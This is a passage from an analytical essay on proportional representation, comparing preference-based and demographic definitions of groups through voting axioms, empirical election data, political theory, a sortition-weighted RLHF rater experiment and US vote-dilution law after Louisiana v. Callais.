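The axiom is a reasonable test of how a rule chooses from a given list. Once f is off the list, no available candidate could have represented all 20 people, so it would be odd to blame the rule for not electing one. But a committee can pass the test even if the nomination process was unfair. The argument for naming a candidate is persuasive about what the count can put right, but much weaker about which people share an interest.

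Approval ballots cause part of the difficulty because they don't record weak support. In Skowron (2026), *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities*, voters score each candidate, and a group's agreed value for a candidate is the lowest score any member gives. Suppose each southern-young voter gives her own d-candidate ten points, the other three d-candidates two points each and everyone else none. The 20 then agree that d1 is worth at least two points. The version of EJR for scores requires that at least one of them give the winners a total of at least two points, so the PAV committee fails and a committee with d1 passes.

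The southern-young would have a claim with the same candidates on the ballot, as long as all of them see some merit in each other's choices. But a single voter could defeat that claim by scoring all four candidates at zero, because the remaining 19 would fall short of a quota. If she scored only three at zero, the 20 could still unite behind her favourite. Score ballots also make the core less useful as a standard, because in some elections no committee is in it.

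### What a smaller quota changes

Organisers can lower the number of voters a group needs instead of relaxing the agreement it must show. Becker and Frank motivate this with an example of ten voters and two seats, where the quota is five voters. One committee satisfies JR but leaves two groups of four voters unrepresented, each one voter short of the quota, although another committee would represent both.

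The Droop quota is the usual alternative, and Casey and Elkind prove that some committee always meets the Droop versions of JR, EJR, FJR and EJR+. Becker and Frank let the quota vary with the ballots. They multiply n/k by a number α and look for the smallest α at which some committee still satisfies the condition. For EJR+, such a committee exists in every election if α is above k/(k+1). With 100 voters and five seats, this means any quota above 16⅔ voters, though many elections allow a much lower one.

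In the main example, a lower quota helps bloc A before it helps anyone else. The table gives the seats that each group can claim under EJR.

| Quota | Bloc A | Bloc B | Each group of five southern-young | Total claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Hare) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 17 (Droop) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 11 |

At a quota of 15, bloc A is entitled to the fifth seat. At 12, the claims exceed the number of seats, so no committee can satisfy them all. The lowest workable quota is therefore just above 12 (an α of just over 0.6), while the southern-young would need a quota of five to claim the seat. Lowering the quota thus gives the free seat to the largest bloc. This fits Becker and Frank's general result that when voters divide into parties, minimising α for EJR gives the same seats as the D'Hondt method, as PAV does.

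JR allows a lower quota because it requires only one winner per group. Any quota above five works, since only blocs A and B then have claims. At exactly five, six groups each have a claim to one of the five seats. But JR does not distinguish the PAV committee from the Chamberlin–Courant committee. Its α-value depends on the size of the largest group of voters who support the same candidate but have no winner. The PAV committee leaves out all 20 southern-young voters and the Chamberlin–Courant committee leaves out only the supporters of d4, but that largest group has five members in both cases, so both committees get an α-value of 0.25.

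The measure can even favour leaving out more people, if they are scattered. Becker and Frank describe a company choosing three representatives for four sites of five people each. Everyone approves a candidate for their own site. Each site has a manager, a salesperson and an engineer, who also approve a company-wide candidate for their role, and two working students, who approve only the site candidate.

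PAV elects three site candidates, which leaves all five people at the fourth site without a winner. The committee with the lowest α-value for JR consists of the three role candidates and leaves eight students without a winner, but no more than two of them share a candidate, so the α-value falls from 0.75 to 0.3. Becker and Frank prefer this committee because no site goes entirely unrepresented. That is a fair reason if the sites are the groups that matter. But students across the company may share interests that their ballots do not record, and the committee scores better on this measure because the unrepresented students' votes are scattered.

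### Diversity as the aim

Aiming for diversity instead of proportionality may favour scattered voters. The Chamberlin–Courant score, which measures diversity, rises with each southern-young voter who gets a winner they support, even if these voters disagree with one another. Chingoma and colleagues find the score too individualistic because people belong to communities, and they propose a way to represent distinct groups instead.

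A few bland candidates whom everyone can accept might satisfy the existing conditions while expressing no group's particular views. The Distinctive Representation axiom addresses this concern by requiring that a committee satisfy justified representation (JR) and that every winner have exactly one quota of supporters, rounded up to a whole number. Many elections have no such committee, so a local version requires only that no single swap bring a winner's support closer to a quota without breaking JR. It does not require replacing a candidate who has a full quota of supporters with one who does not.

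In the main example, b1 and b2 have exactly 20 supporters each, the a-candidates have 60 and the d-candidates have five. The Chamberlin–Courant committee a1, b1, d1, d2, d3 fails the local version, because replacing d1 with b2 would raise that seat's support from five to 20. The PAV committee also fails, because b2 could replace a4. Every committee that passes includes b1, b2 and at least one a-candidate. The other two seats may go to d-candidates, but a1, a2, a3, b1, b2 also passes, and it gives the southern-young no winner.

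So the axiom gives a second seat to a bloc of 20 people who all vote alike, and nothing to 20 people who do not. This case is awkward for the axiom because b1 and b2 have identical supporters, so electing both adds little variety. The axiom may do better on real ballots. Using data from US Supreme Court opinions, Chingoma and colleagues tested a rule that satisfies the local version. They counted how many different ballots could still be told apart by looking only at the winners, and this rule was one of the two best. But by moving from individuals to groups, they again require a group to share a candidate, which brings back the problem of the diffuse viewpoint.

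### How often voters form large groups

These gaps would matter little if most voters belonged to cohesive groups. The best evidence from political elections comes from Scottish local council elections, which use ranked ballots and usually fill three or four seats per ward. In *Proportional Representation in Practice*, Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,070 of these elections, held between 2007 and 2022, for solid coalitions, Dummett's groups of voters who share the same top candidates.

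In 294 elections, or 27.5 per cent, no coalition was large enough to restrict the result, so any committee would have met Dummett's condition. In another 592, or 55.3 per cent, a single coalition could claim one seat. Several coalitions had claims to seats in only 184 elections, or 17.2 per cent.

The Baillieston ward of Glasgow shows how a large body of support can fail to count as a bloc. In 2022 it elected three councillors, and its two Labour candidates together took 38.4 per cent of first preferences. But only 31.3 per cent of voters ranked both above all other candidates, short of the required third. Some Labour voters ranked only one of the two, and others put a candidate from another party second.

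In Scotland, 58 per cent of voters rank fewer candidates than there are seats. To see how much this mattered, Bardal and colleagues filled in the missing ranks by copying the patterns of voters who had ranked more candidates. In Baillieston the coalition grew only to 32.4 per cent, still less than a third. Across all the elections, the share in which any committee would do fell from 27.5 to 21.8 per cent. Most of the lack of agreement therefore had some cause other than short ballots.

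The choice of quota matters more in a case like this. Bardal and colleagues tested coalitions against the Hare quota, but Scottish elections use the smaller Droop quota. With three seats, the Droop quota is just over a quarter of the vote, so Baillieston's Labour coalition would have had a claim to one seat. Their counts therefore understate how often groups would qualify under Scotland's quota. They also found that in most elections some committee could satisfy the condition with a quota only about 0.4 to 0.6 times the Hare quota.

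A condition that applies to few groups is also a poor test of a voting rule. Bardal and colleagues included a majoritarian rule that lets barely more than half of the voters take every seat. That rule chose a different committee from the Scottish system in 485 elections but violated Dummett's condition in only nine. A version of EJR+ for ranked ballots ruled out somewhat more committees.

| Condition | Elections in which fewer than 25% of possible committees satisfy it | Fewer than 50% | Fewer than 100% |
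|---|---|---|---|
| Dummett's condition | 3.9% | 25.7% | 72.5% |
| EJR+ for ranked ballots | 6.0% | 33.4% | 93.9% |

Results can differ with approval ballots, since voters may mark many options. Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, used votes from participatory budgeting, in which residents choose local projects for public funding. They ignored the projects' costs and treated each budgeting vote as a committee election with half as many seats as projects. They could estimate the share of possible committees that satisfy each condition in 360 elections. In 56 of them, at most 5 per cent of committees satisfied EJR+, and in 24, at most 25 per cent satisfied JR. In roughly a quarter of the elections, however, more than 95 per cent satisfied EJR+.

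These figures probably overstate how often the conditions matter. Boehmer and colleagues chose the number of seats because, of the values they tried, it gave the most elections in which EJR+ excluded a noticeable share of committees. In one Warsaw district, adding a single seat changed the shares greatly. How often the conditions matter also depends on the type of data. In the Supreme Court data that Chingoma and colleagues used, almost every candidate had a quota of supporters once there were three or more seats, while in ballots from French voting experiments fewer did.

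Even where the conditions exclude many committees, they leave room for choice. In 329 of the 369 budgeting elections in their dataset, Boehmer and colleagues found two committees that satisfy JR and share no members. In 82.8 per cent of elections in the Scottish data, coalitions could claim at most one seat under the Hare quota. Organisers could often have reserved a seat for voters with no winner, as Monroe's rule did for the supporters of d1, without taking a seat from any group entitled to it.

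## Groups defined by demographic category

Under a demographic definition, young southerners can claim a seat once the organisers list them as a group, even though they split their votes four ways.

### From a category to a share

Turning a demographic category into a claim to representation takes four steps. The organisers choose the attributes that matter, count the people who have them, set a target share for each category, and then select or reweight people until the shares match. Selection suits bodies whose members hold seats. With raters, reweighting works well because a developer can keep everyone's judgments and adjust the weight each person's judgments get.

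A rater's weight is her group's target share of the pool divided by its actual share. Suppose a developer wants its raters to match the 100 people in the example, but only ten of its 200 raters are young southerners. They make up 5 per cent of the pool and should make up 20 per cent, so each gets a weight of 4, while everyone else gets about 0.84. A careless rater among the ten distorts the results almost five times as much as a careless rater outside the group. Weighting cannot make up for the absence of young southerners if the pool contains none.

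If groups are defined by both age and region, the two northern groups have one and a half quotas each and the two southern groups have one each. Every group can therefore claim one of the five seats, and the two northern groups have equal claims to the fifth seat.

The American political theorist Jane Mansbridge (1999) points out in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that a random sample reproduces all of a population's characteristics in rough proportion, whereas reserved seats require someone to pick the groups. But small samples are unreliable. If the organisers drew five of the 100 people at random, they would miss the southern-young about 32 per cent of the time. Volunteers also differ from the people who stay away, so organisers who draw lots often add demographic quotas, which still require them to choose categories.

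### Why people who vote differently might share a claim

Mill wanted every sizeable minority opinion to have its members of parliament, but he did not ask whether members of minority groups would sit in parliament. The British political theorist Anne Phillips (2000), in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, calls this representation of opinions a politics of ideas. She argues for adding a politics of presence, in which an assembly also roughly matches the population in characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and race.

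Her argument rests on the freedom representatives have once elected. Voters expect them to deliberate as well as keep their promises, and when they deliberate, their judgment depends on what they know from their own lives. If they only carried out promises made beforehand, it would hardly matter who they were. The argument is therefore a reason to care who sits in a parliament or on a panel of raters. It applies only indirectly to a committee of statements or model outputs, which have no experience to draw on, through the people who write or judge them.

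Mansbridge narrows the case for demographic representation by separating two functions of an assembly. When interests conflict and members settle the matter by voting, each interest should have votes in proportion to the number of people who share it, but almost anyone can cast those votes. A right-handed member who fears losing left-handers' support will vote as left-handers wish. When members are still working out what a problem is, a member who lacks a group's experience is less able to represent that group.

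Having a representative from the group matters most for interests that Mansbridge calls uncrystallized, on which parties have no settled positions and candidates have not campaigned. In 1993 an amendment in the US Senate would have renewed a design patent featuring the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only black senator, noticed it, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to defeat it. She had almost certainly never mentioned the subject in her campaign, so her voters could not have expressed a view on it through their ballots. The southern-young, who live on a flood plain, are in a similar position. None of the 11 candidates on the original ballot has mentioned flooding, but a representative who rents a home there might spot a bad drainage plan.

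Distrust is another reason. A history of domination tends to make the dominant group inattentive and the other group wary, so people may speak more freely to a representative from their own group. Mansbridge cites a study by Claudine Gay in which black Americans were more likely to contact their representative if that person was black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no such difference, which suggests that the benefit varies by group. In *Voice, Trust, and Memory* (1998), the political theorist Melissa Williams also makes past exclusion central. Mansbridge reports that Williams's two criteria for special representation are present inequality and a history of discrimination, and notes that many groups would meet them, including people aged 18 to 21.

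The remaining arguments concern a group's standing. If the law once barred a group from voting, its absence from parliament can suggest that its members are unfit to govern. Mansbridge argues that seeing them in office changes this impression, especially among the advantaged, and makes the excluded group see the system as more legitimate. The effect on legitimacy is less certain. In *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge accepts Katherine Tate's finding that black Americans feel better represented by black legislators but do not come to trust the wider system more.

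None of these arguments requires members of a group to vote alike. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues that people in similar social positions share a perspective, meaning the experience and questions they bring to a discussion, but can still reach different conclusions. Four young southerners could all have lived with the risk of flooding, but one might want higher walls and another might want help to move. Young also rejects the assumption that citizens must either set aside their group ties or compete as selfish interest groups.

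A shared category does not ensure that a representative will act on what she knows. Mansbridge describes Irene Diamond's research on the New Hampshire legislature, which in the 1970s had the highest share of women of any American state's. Most of those women did not see themselves as acting for women. In Britain, the share of women in the House of Commons doubled in 1997 to just over 18 per cent, mainly because the Labour Party took steps to select more women. When the Labour government then ended special benefits for single parents, its new women members had no clear mandate to oppose it. Phillips uses the episode to show a conflict, since voters had elected them as Labour candidates and not as delegates of women.

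### The objection that categories treat members as alike

Mansbridge thinks the greatest drawback of reserving places for a group is that it encourages essentialism, the belief that all members share some basic nature that outsiders lack. If only women can represent women, any woman would seem able to represent them all. The group's dominant members can then present their own concerns as the whole group's. Mansbridge gives the example of a 16-member Illinois commission on the status of women that considered changing the burden of proof in rape cases. The commission had one black member, and Mansbridge doubts that it gave much attention to black women's particular reasons for caution about the change, including racism in the police and the history of lynching.

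She replies that the case for representing a group can rest on the group's circumstances rather than on a shared nature. She suggests three questions. Does something in the electoral process keep the group's share of seats below its share of the population? Do its members consider themselves able to represent themselves? Have dominant groups ever deliberately made it difficult or illegal for them to do so? If the answer to all three is yes, the group is a good candidate for special measures, which should end once the barriers are gone.

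This is a good answer to the charge of essentialism, because recognising that a law kept people from voting doesn't require assuming that they think alike. But the southern-young could no longer claim a seat simply because there are 20 of them. The organisers would have to establish that something had kept them out. Someone must also judge the history, and whoever does so would still have the power to decide which groups are listed.

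Phillips makes the related argument that if discrimination works through categories, it cannot be corrected without using them. She gives priority to gender, ethnicity and race because structures of power have made them sources of disadvantage. She would add religion in Northern Ireland but not in the rest of the United Kingdom. She admits that her selection is partly tactical, because she did not want to weaken the case for women by adding too many other groups. She also finds her treatment of class inadequate.

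Temporary measures reduce the risk of fixing identities in place, but it is difficult to decide when to end them. In a comment on Phillips, the political scientist Drude Dahlerup recalls that Denmark's Social Democrats dropped their quotas for women in 1996, after younger women in the party argued that they no longer needed quotas. At the next European election, the party put four middle-aged men at the top of its list.

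In 1999 Mansbridge preferred arrangements that were easy to change, such as party decisions, cumulative voting and training for candidates, and she considered permanent quotas the most rigid option. By 2023 she was much more favourable to some quotas outside the United States. She cites Ana Catalano Weeks, who found that legal gender quotas in wealthy democracies drew attention to issues such as parental leave that party leaders might otherwise have avoided. Mansbridge still thinks more flexible methods may work better for other disadvantaged groups and for people who belong to several of them.

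### Who would fill the southern-young seat

Suppose the organisers reserve a seat for young southerners, and candidates d1, d2, d3 and d4 all belong to that group. Whichever of them takes the seat, 15 of the 20 young southern voters will not have approved her.

The difficulty depends partly on what the organisers mean by representing a group. Phillips distinguishes giving a group its own spokespeople from giving its members a fairer share of ordinary seats. Under the second arrangement, any young southerner could fill the group's seat. If a4 were a young southerner, the PAV committee would already comply, although none of the southern-young voters approves her. Phillips prefers this arrangement because it does not confine representatives to their group's affairs, but she accepts that it gives the group no way to hold them to account.

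A separate electoral roll, like the one New Zealand uses for its Māori seats, would create that link. But the 20 voters' present ballots would produce a four-way tie. Phillips also describes a proposal close to Young's, in which a group chooses its representatives by whatever method it finds most reliable. The southern-young might then meet and discover that they all want someone to campaign on flood defences, as candidate f did when she was added to the ballot. A guaranteed seat would give them a reason to organise, whereas under a preference-based rule they must agree before they get anything.

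Even without such an agreement, d1 could tell the committee what life on the flood plain is like, which would be useful to all 20. But when the committee votes on matters that divide the 20, she may represent the views of only five. The reserved seat is therefore easier to defend on a body that investigates problems than on one that mainly settles conflicts.

Mansbridge argues that disadvantaged groups usually need representatives in proportion to their size in practice, even though one person is in theory enough to bring a perspective into a discussion. Several members can develop ideas together, support one another and spread out across subcommittees. Most important, in her view, they can show the group's internal disagreements. Representing all four southern-young positions would take four of the five seats, far more than 20 people can claim. On a committee of 20, they could claim exactly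 four. The quota would be five voters, so the supporters of each d-candidate would also qualify as a preference group, and the two definitions would give the southern-young the same seats.

### Demographic panels in AI training

Adding a rater costs much less than adding a member of parliament, so developers can use larger panels. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* uses a method from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers often draw members by lot from a pool of volunteers, subject to demographic quotas. The experiment uses 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset that records its raters' demographics. The quotas match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, one attribute at a time. The largest panel that could meet every quota to within a tenth of its target had 145 members.

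Many panels of 145 raters would meet the quotas. An algorithm sets the odds of drawing each panel so that the rater with the lowest chance of selection has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. Raters with the same recorded attributes have the same chance of selection.

The lottery can be used in training in two ways. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons, giving each member equal weight. The Soft Panel method uses everyone's comparisons and weights each rater by their chance of selection. A rater who would be selected in half of all draws counts half as much as one who would be selected in every draw. The Soft Panel's training objective therefore equals the average of the Hard Panel's objective over all possible draws.

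Both methods use direct preference optimisation on versions of Meta's Llama model. The test used 3,000 questions, which GPT-5.2 wrote based on 75 rules for AI behaviour. An earlier project had drawn up the rules with a broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults. Five models answered each question, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers five times by how well they followed the rules. First place earned four points and last place earned none.

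| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average points, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the unweighted model 62 per cent of the time, and the Soft Panel model did so 52 per cent of the time. The order in the table was the same for two smaller models.

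These results are weaker evidence for demographic balance than they first appear. If balance explained the Hard Panel's success, the Soft Panel should have done about as well, because it has the same objective on average. The experiment drew only one Hard Panel, which may have done well by chance. Every model also received the same number of training steps, so training went through the Hard Panel's comparisons about 20 times and the full dataset only twice. Cutting the Hard Panel's steps by more than a third did not change the models' ranking, but still left about 12 passes through its data. The experiment did not include a random panel of 145 raters, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Even the Soft Panel's small gain may have a cause other than balance, since the unweighted method also gave more influence to people who had made more comparisons.

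Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, although the panel was meant to match the US population. GPT-5.2's five rankings of the answers agreed well with one another, so it was a consistent judge, but Americans might have ranked them differently.

Matching the raters to the population also does not make the outputs proportional. The emoji lovers in Peters's toy case have their proportional share of the raters but still lose every prompt that the majority decides. The test could not detect this kind of loss because it scored answers against one set of rules, not by how well they suited each group.

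### When a group is also a voting bloc

Measuring results group by group can change which voting rules look fair. In *The group perspective on fairness in multi-winner voting rules*, Quinn and Duchin (2024) place voters and candidates as points on a plane, where distance stands for disagreement. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Quinn and Duchin measure a bloc's disagreement with a set of candidates by adding up the distances from every voter in the bloc to every candidate in the set.

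A bloc B with |B| of the n voters has a share of ⌊k|B|/n⌋ of the k winners, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With four winners, a bloc of 30 per cent has a share of one and a bloc of 24 per cent has none. Quinn and Duchin then define group inefficiency as

I(B) = (cost to B of its share of the winners) ÷ (cost to B of an equal number from all the candidates),

choosing the candidates who cost the bloc least in each case. A value of 1 means the bloc could not have done better, and higher values are worse. Applying the formula to all voters together gives the overall inefficiency.

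Two sets of winners can have the same overall inefficiency but very different group inefficiency. Suppose 50 voters stand at 0 on a line and 50 at 10, and four winners must be chosen from eight candidates: two at 1, two at 9 and four at 5. If the winners are the two at 1 and the two at 9, each voter's distances to them add up to 20. The total is also 20 if all four winners are at 5, so the overall inefficiency is the same. But each bloc's share is two winners, and the closest two are 1 away from the bloc's voters in the first case and 5 away in the second. The group inefficiency is therefore 1 in the first case and 5 in the second.

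In the main experiment, two blocs of 50 voters elect four winners from 20 candidates. Each bloc is scattered around its own centre, and the candidates are spread evenly over a larger square. Quinn and Duchin ran it 10,000 times under a range of voting rules. The single transferable vote (STV) works like Hare's plan but uses the Droop quota. When nobody reaches the quota, the last-placed candidate drops out and that candidate's ballots pass to their next choices. Under the Borda rule, a first place among 20 candidates earns 19 points, a second place 18 and so on.

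STV and Monroe's rule did extremely well for each bloc but were ordinary for the electorate as a whole. Borda did best for the electorate as a whole but badly for both blocs, because it tends to elect compromise candidates positioned between them. In six further experiments, Quinn and Duchin varied the sizes of the two blocs, used four blocs, raised the number of winners to five or increased the electorate to 10,000. For the rules they could test at that size, the main findings did not change significantly.

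When the two blocs differed in size, small blocs fared worst under bloc voting and under a deliberately unreasonable rule that lets one randomly chosen voter pick every winner. Bloc voting, which is common in American local elections, counts each voter's top k choices equally. Over 10,000 elections with equal blocs, the random-voter rule's winners were spread out much like those of proportional rules, even though a single voter chose the whole committee each time. Averages over many elections can therefore hide how badly a bloc does in any one of them.

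Quinn and Duchin use these findings to criticise guarantees based on the worst result across all possible sets of voters. The whole electorate is one of those sets, so the worst result can never be better than the overall inefficiency. A rule such as STV therefore looks mediocre even if it serves the two blocs well. This is a good reason not to compare rules only by their worst case when the important groups are known. When they are not known, a guarantee that covers every group still has the advantage that nobody has to list the groups in advance.

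The experiments do not show that those important groups should be demographic. Quinn and Duchin created their blocs by placing voters in different parts of the plane, so each bloc has its own preferences by construction. If a demographic group drew half its members from each bloc, its preferences would mirror those of the whole electorate. Compromise candidates would then suit it well on this measure, and Borda would look better for it than STV. Quinn and Duchin have in mind American elections polarised by race, where a racial minority may prefer different candidates from the majority and repeatedly lose.

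## The American legal test: a racial group that must show it votes together

United States voting law combines the demographic definition with the preference-based one. People of the same race can bring a claim together, but to succeed they must show that they vote together. The southern-young would fail both tests, because they split their votes four ways and the law does not protect groups defined by age or region. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided 6 to 3 on 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court made it much harder for a racial group to prove that it votes together in the sense the law requires.

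### Votes that count for little

An electoral system can leave a racial minority free to vote but with almost no chance of electing anyone it wants. American lawyers call this vote dilution. If a whole city votes on every council seat, a white majority that votes together can win them all. If the city uses districts, a mapmaker can "crack" a minority by spreading it thinly across several, or "pack" it into one when it could have been the majority in two.

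Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 prohibits racial discrimination in voting. In 1980 a plurality of the Supreme Court read it as covering only intentional discrimination, which is hard to prove. Congress responded in 1982 with a test based on results, under which members of a racial group must not have "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to elect representatives of their choice. Some senators feared that courts would start awarding seats by population share, so the final text also denies groups any right to seats in proportion to their numbers.

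*Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986) began when black voters in North Carolina challenged districts that each elected several legislators. The Supreme Court set three preconditions for such a claim:

1. The minority is large enough, and lives close enough together, to form a majority in a single-member district.
2. The minority is "politically cohesive".
3. The white majority votes as a bloc and usually defeats the minority's preferred candidate.

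A group that proved all three still had to persuade the court that, given the totality of the circumstances, elections were not equally open to its members. Judges considered the area's history of discrimination, racial appeals in campaigns and how often minority candidates had won.

Justice Brennan wrote that cohesion matters because an electoral system cannot thwart a minority's distinctive interests if its members do not vote together. The legal standard for cohesion is looser than the one in social choice theory, since members need only support the same candidates for the most part. Size matters because a minority that could not win a district anywhere cannot blame the existing system for its defeats.

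Because the claim is tied to a district, where a group's members live matters as much as how many there are. If the 100 people in the example voted in five districts of 20, any 11 who lived side by side could form a majority in one district, although 11 is little more than half a Hare quota. A group of 40 spread evenly across the districts would have no claim, because it would have only eight members in each.

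### Working out how a race voted from precinct totals

Ballots are secret, so nobody can count how black residents voted. Officials publish vote totals for each precinct, the small area that shares a polling place, and population records show roughly who lives there. Statisticians use these totals to estimate how each group voted, a method called ecological inference.

According to the Supreme Court, the trial court in Gingles relied mainly on Bernard Grofman, a political scientist who analysed 53 elections with black candidates. He used two methods. Extreme case analysis looks at precincts where nearly everyone is of one race. Ecological regression fits a straight line through the results of all the precincts. Suppose three precincts give a black candidate the following votes.

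| Precinct | Black voters | White voters | Votes for the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 10 | 90 | 26 |
| Central | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| West | 90 | 10 | 74 |

Each step from one precinct to the next replaces 40 white voters with black voters and adds 24 votes for the candidate, or 0.6 votes per voter replaced. If we extend the line in both directions, she would get 20 votes in an all-white precinct and 80 in an all-black precinct. The regression estimate of her support is therefore 80 per cent among black voters and 20 per cent among white voters.

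That estimate assumes that people of each race vote the same way wherever they live. Suppose instead that neighbours vote alike, so that the candidate gets 26 per cent support from each race in East, 50 per cent in Central and 74 per cent in West. The totals are the same, but Black support is now about 63 per cent overall and white support about 37 per cent, even though there is no difference between the races in any precinct.

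The totals still limit how black voters could have voted. At most ten of the candidate's 74 votes in West came from white voters, so at least 64 of the precinct's 90 black voters, or 71 per cent, supported the candidate. In Central, black support could be anything from zero to 100 per cent, and across all three precincts it could be anywhere between 43 and 89 per cent. Kim and colleagues met a similar limit when they estimated group sizes from anonymous comparisons. Segregated precincts give the firmest evidence, but black people who live in them may vote differently from those in mixed areas.

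In Gingles the differences were large. The trial court found that in 51 of the 53 elections, black voters alone would have produced a different result from white voters alone. An estimate can be off by several points and still support that conclusion. Plaintiffs now also have to find out why the two groups vote differently, which is much harder to do with the same kind of data.

### Louisiana's second majority-black district

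Louisiana has six seats in the US House of Representatives, and about a third of its people are black. After the 2020 census, its legislature drew a map with one majority-black district. In 2022 a federal court held that this probably violated Section 2, because black voters could form a majority in a second district of reasonable shape. It found that as few as 12 per cent of white voters would support the candidates black voters preferred in statewide contests. The legislature then drew a second majority-black district. It ran the district about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge to protect the state's leading Republican members of Congress.

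Another set of voters challenged the new district as a racial gerrymander, arguing that the state had sorted people into districts mainly by race. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids this unless the state has a compelling reason, even if no one's vote loses weight. A legislature could therefore face lawsuits both for ignoring race and for relying on it.

For more than 30 years, the Supreme Court had assumed without deciding that obeying the Voting Rights Act could be a compelling reason. In *Callais* the justices held that it can be, but they narrowed what the Act requires. A state now violates Section 2 only if the evidence supports a strong inference that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. On this reading, the Act had never required Louisiana to draw a second majority-black district, so the state had no compelling reason to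 draw one.

Justice Alito's majority opinion keeps the Gingles framework but changes what plaintiffs must prove at each stage. One change concerns the illustrative maps plaintiffs submit to show that another majority-minority district is possible.

| What plaintiffs must show | Under Gingles | Since Callais |
|---|---|---|
| An illustrative map | An extra majority-minority district that is reasonably compact and contiguous | The same, but drawn without using race and meeting all the state's lawful goals, including its partisan ones |
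| Voting patterns | The minority votes together, and white bloc voting usually defeats its candidates | Racial bloc voting that party affiliation cannot explain |
| Wider circumstances | Past and present discrimination and their effects | Chiefly present-day intentional discrimination in voting |

### The same votes under the old test and the new one

Suppose a county with 300 black and 700 white voters elects five commissioners, and everyone votes on every seat. Each Party X candidate gets 90 per cent of the black vote and 30 per cent of the white vote. That is 480 votes (270 plus 210), so Party Y wins every seat with 520.

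Under the old test, this is good evidence because the black voters are cohesive, and 70 per cent of white voters oppose their candidates and defeat them every time. If most of the 300 live near one another, they could easily form a majority in one of five districts of 200. They would still have to show that the wider circumstances supported their claim.

Now suppose that everyone votes for the party they belong to, whatever their race.

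| Voters | Black voters who back X's candidates | White voters who back X's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Party X | 270 of 270 | 210 of 210 |
| Members of Party Y | 0 of 30 | 0 of 490 |
| Everyone | 270 of 300 (90%) | 210 of 700 (30%) |

The gap between the races is 60 points overall but zero within each party. Party affiliation explains the entire gap, so the evidence fails the new test.

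The same percentages could pass the test if the county had only one party. Suppose all 1,000 people vote in Party X's primary, which in practice decides the election, and a candidate gets 90 per cent of the black vote and 30 per cent of the white vote. She loses by 480 to 520 as before, but party cannot explain the gap between black and white voters because they all belong to the same party. The Supreme Court's majority describes Gingles similarly. In that part of North Carolina, Democratic primaries effectively chose the winners, and an overwhelming majority of white voters in those primaries did not vote for any black candidate.

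### Why the majority separated race from party

The Supreme Court had held in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) that federal courts cannot hear claims that a map is unfair to a political party. The Court's majority reasoned that where race and party are correlated, people could avoid that ruling by presenting a party's complaint as a racial one. In the county, for example, if a court created a district for black voters, Party X would gain a seat that it could not have obtained by suing on its own behalf.

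The majority also relied on the words "other members of the electorate". Any voter's chance of electing someone depends on who else is in her district, and a legislature may draw districts to protect incumbents or help a party. On this reading, a minority voter, like any other voter, is entitled only to the chance that the state's lawful criteria happen to give her. The 210 white supporters of Party X, for example, lose every election, as the 270 black supporters do.

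Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, would go further and exclude districting from Section 2. He objected that earlier rulings had in effect entitled racial groups to roughly proportional representation and led courts and legislatures to divide voters into black and Hispanic districts. Guinier had also objected to mapmakers deciding which of a voter's identities matters, but she wanted to replace such districts with cumulative voting, while Thomas offers minorities no replacement.

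Two seats out of six would have matched the black third of Louisiana's population exactly, which gives his description some support. But the old test did not award seats by size. An equally large group scattered across the state would have had no claim, and neither would one whose candidates were regularly elected with white support. In her dissent, Justice Kagan pointed out that claims under Section 2 therefore disappear as segregation and racial bloc voting decline. Successful vote-dilution suits had become less common in every decade since 1982.

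### Justice Kagan's circular district

Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, tested the new rule on an imaginary state with a long history of racial discrimination. A circular district in the middle is 90 per cent black, and the five districts around it are each 90 per cent white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and puts one in each of six new districts. If the slices are equal, black voters go from 90 per cent of one district to about 23 per cent of each new district, and can no longer elect the candidates they prefer.

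Before *Callais*, plaintiffs needed only a map of the old circle to show that black voters could form a majority in a sensible district. Now the legislature can reply that it wanted six safe Republican seats. The plaintiffs' map must also produce six, which it cannot do if it includes a heavily Democratic black district. In Kagan's view, the Supreme Court had turned a law about results back into one about motives, an approach Congress had rejected in 1982. The Court had reaffirmed the Gingles test only three years before *Callais*. The majority denied that it required proof of intent, saying that plaintiffs need only raise a strong inference of it.

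Her example refutes the claim that the new rule leaves classic vote dilution illegal, at least where a legislature wants every seat for one party. Plaintiffs might do better where a legislature has left the other party some seats, because they could look for a map with the same party balance in which one of those seats has a black majority. But the state could cite other goals, such as protecting a particular incumbent, and Kagan expected this to defeat claims even when the racial divide is within a single party.

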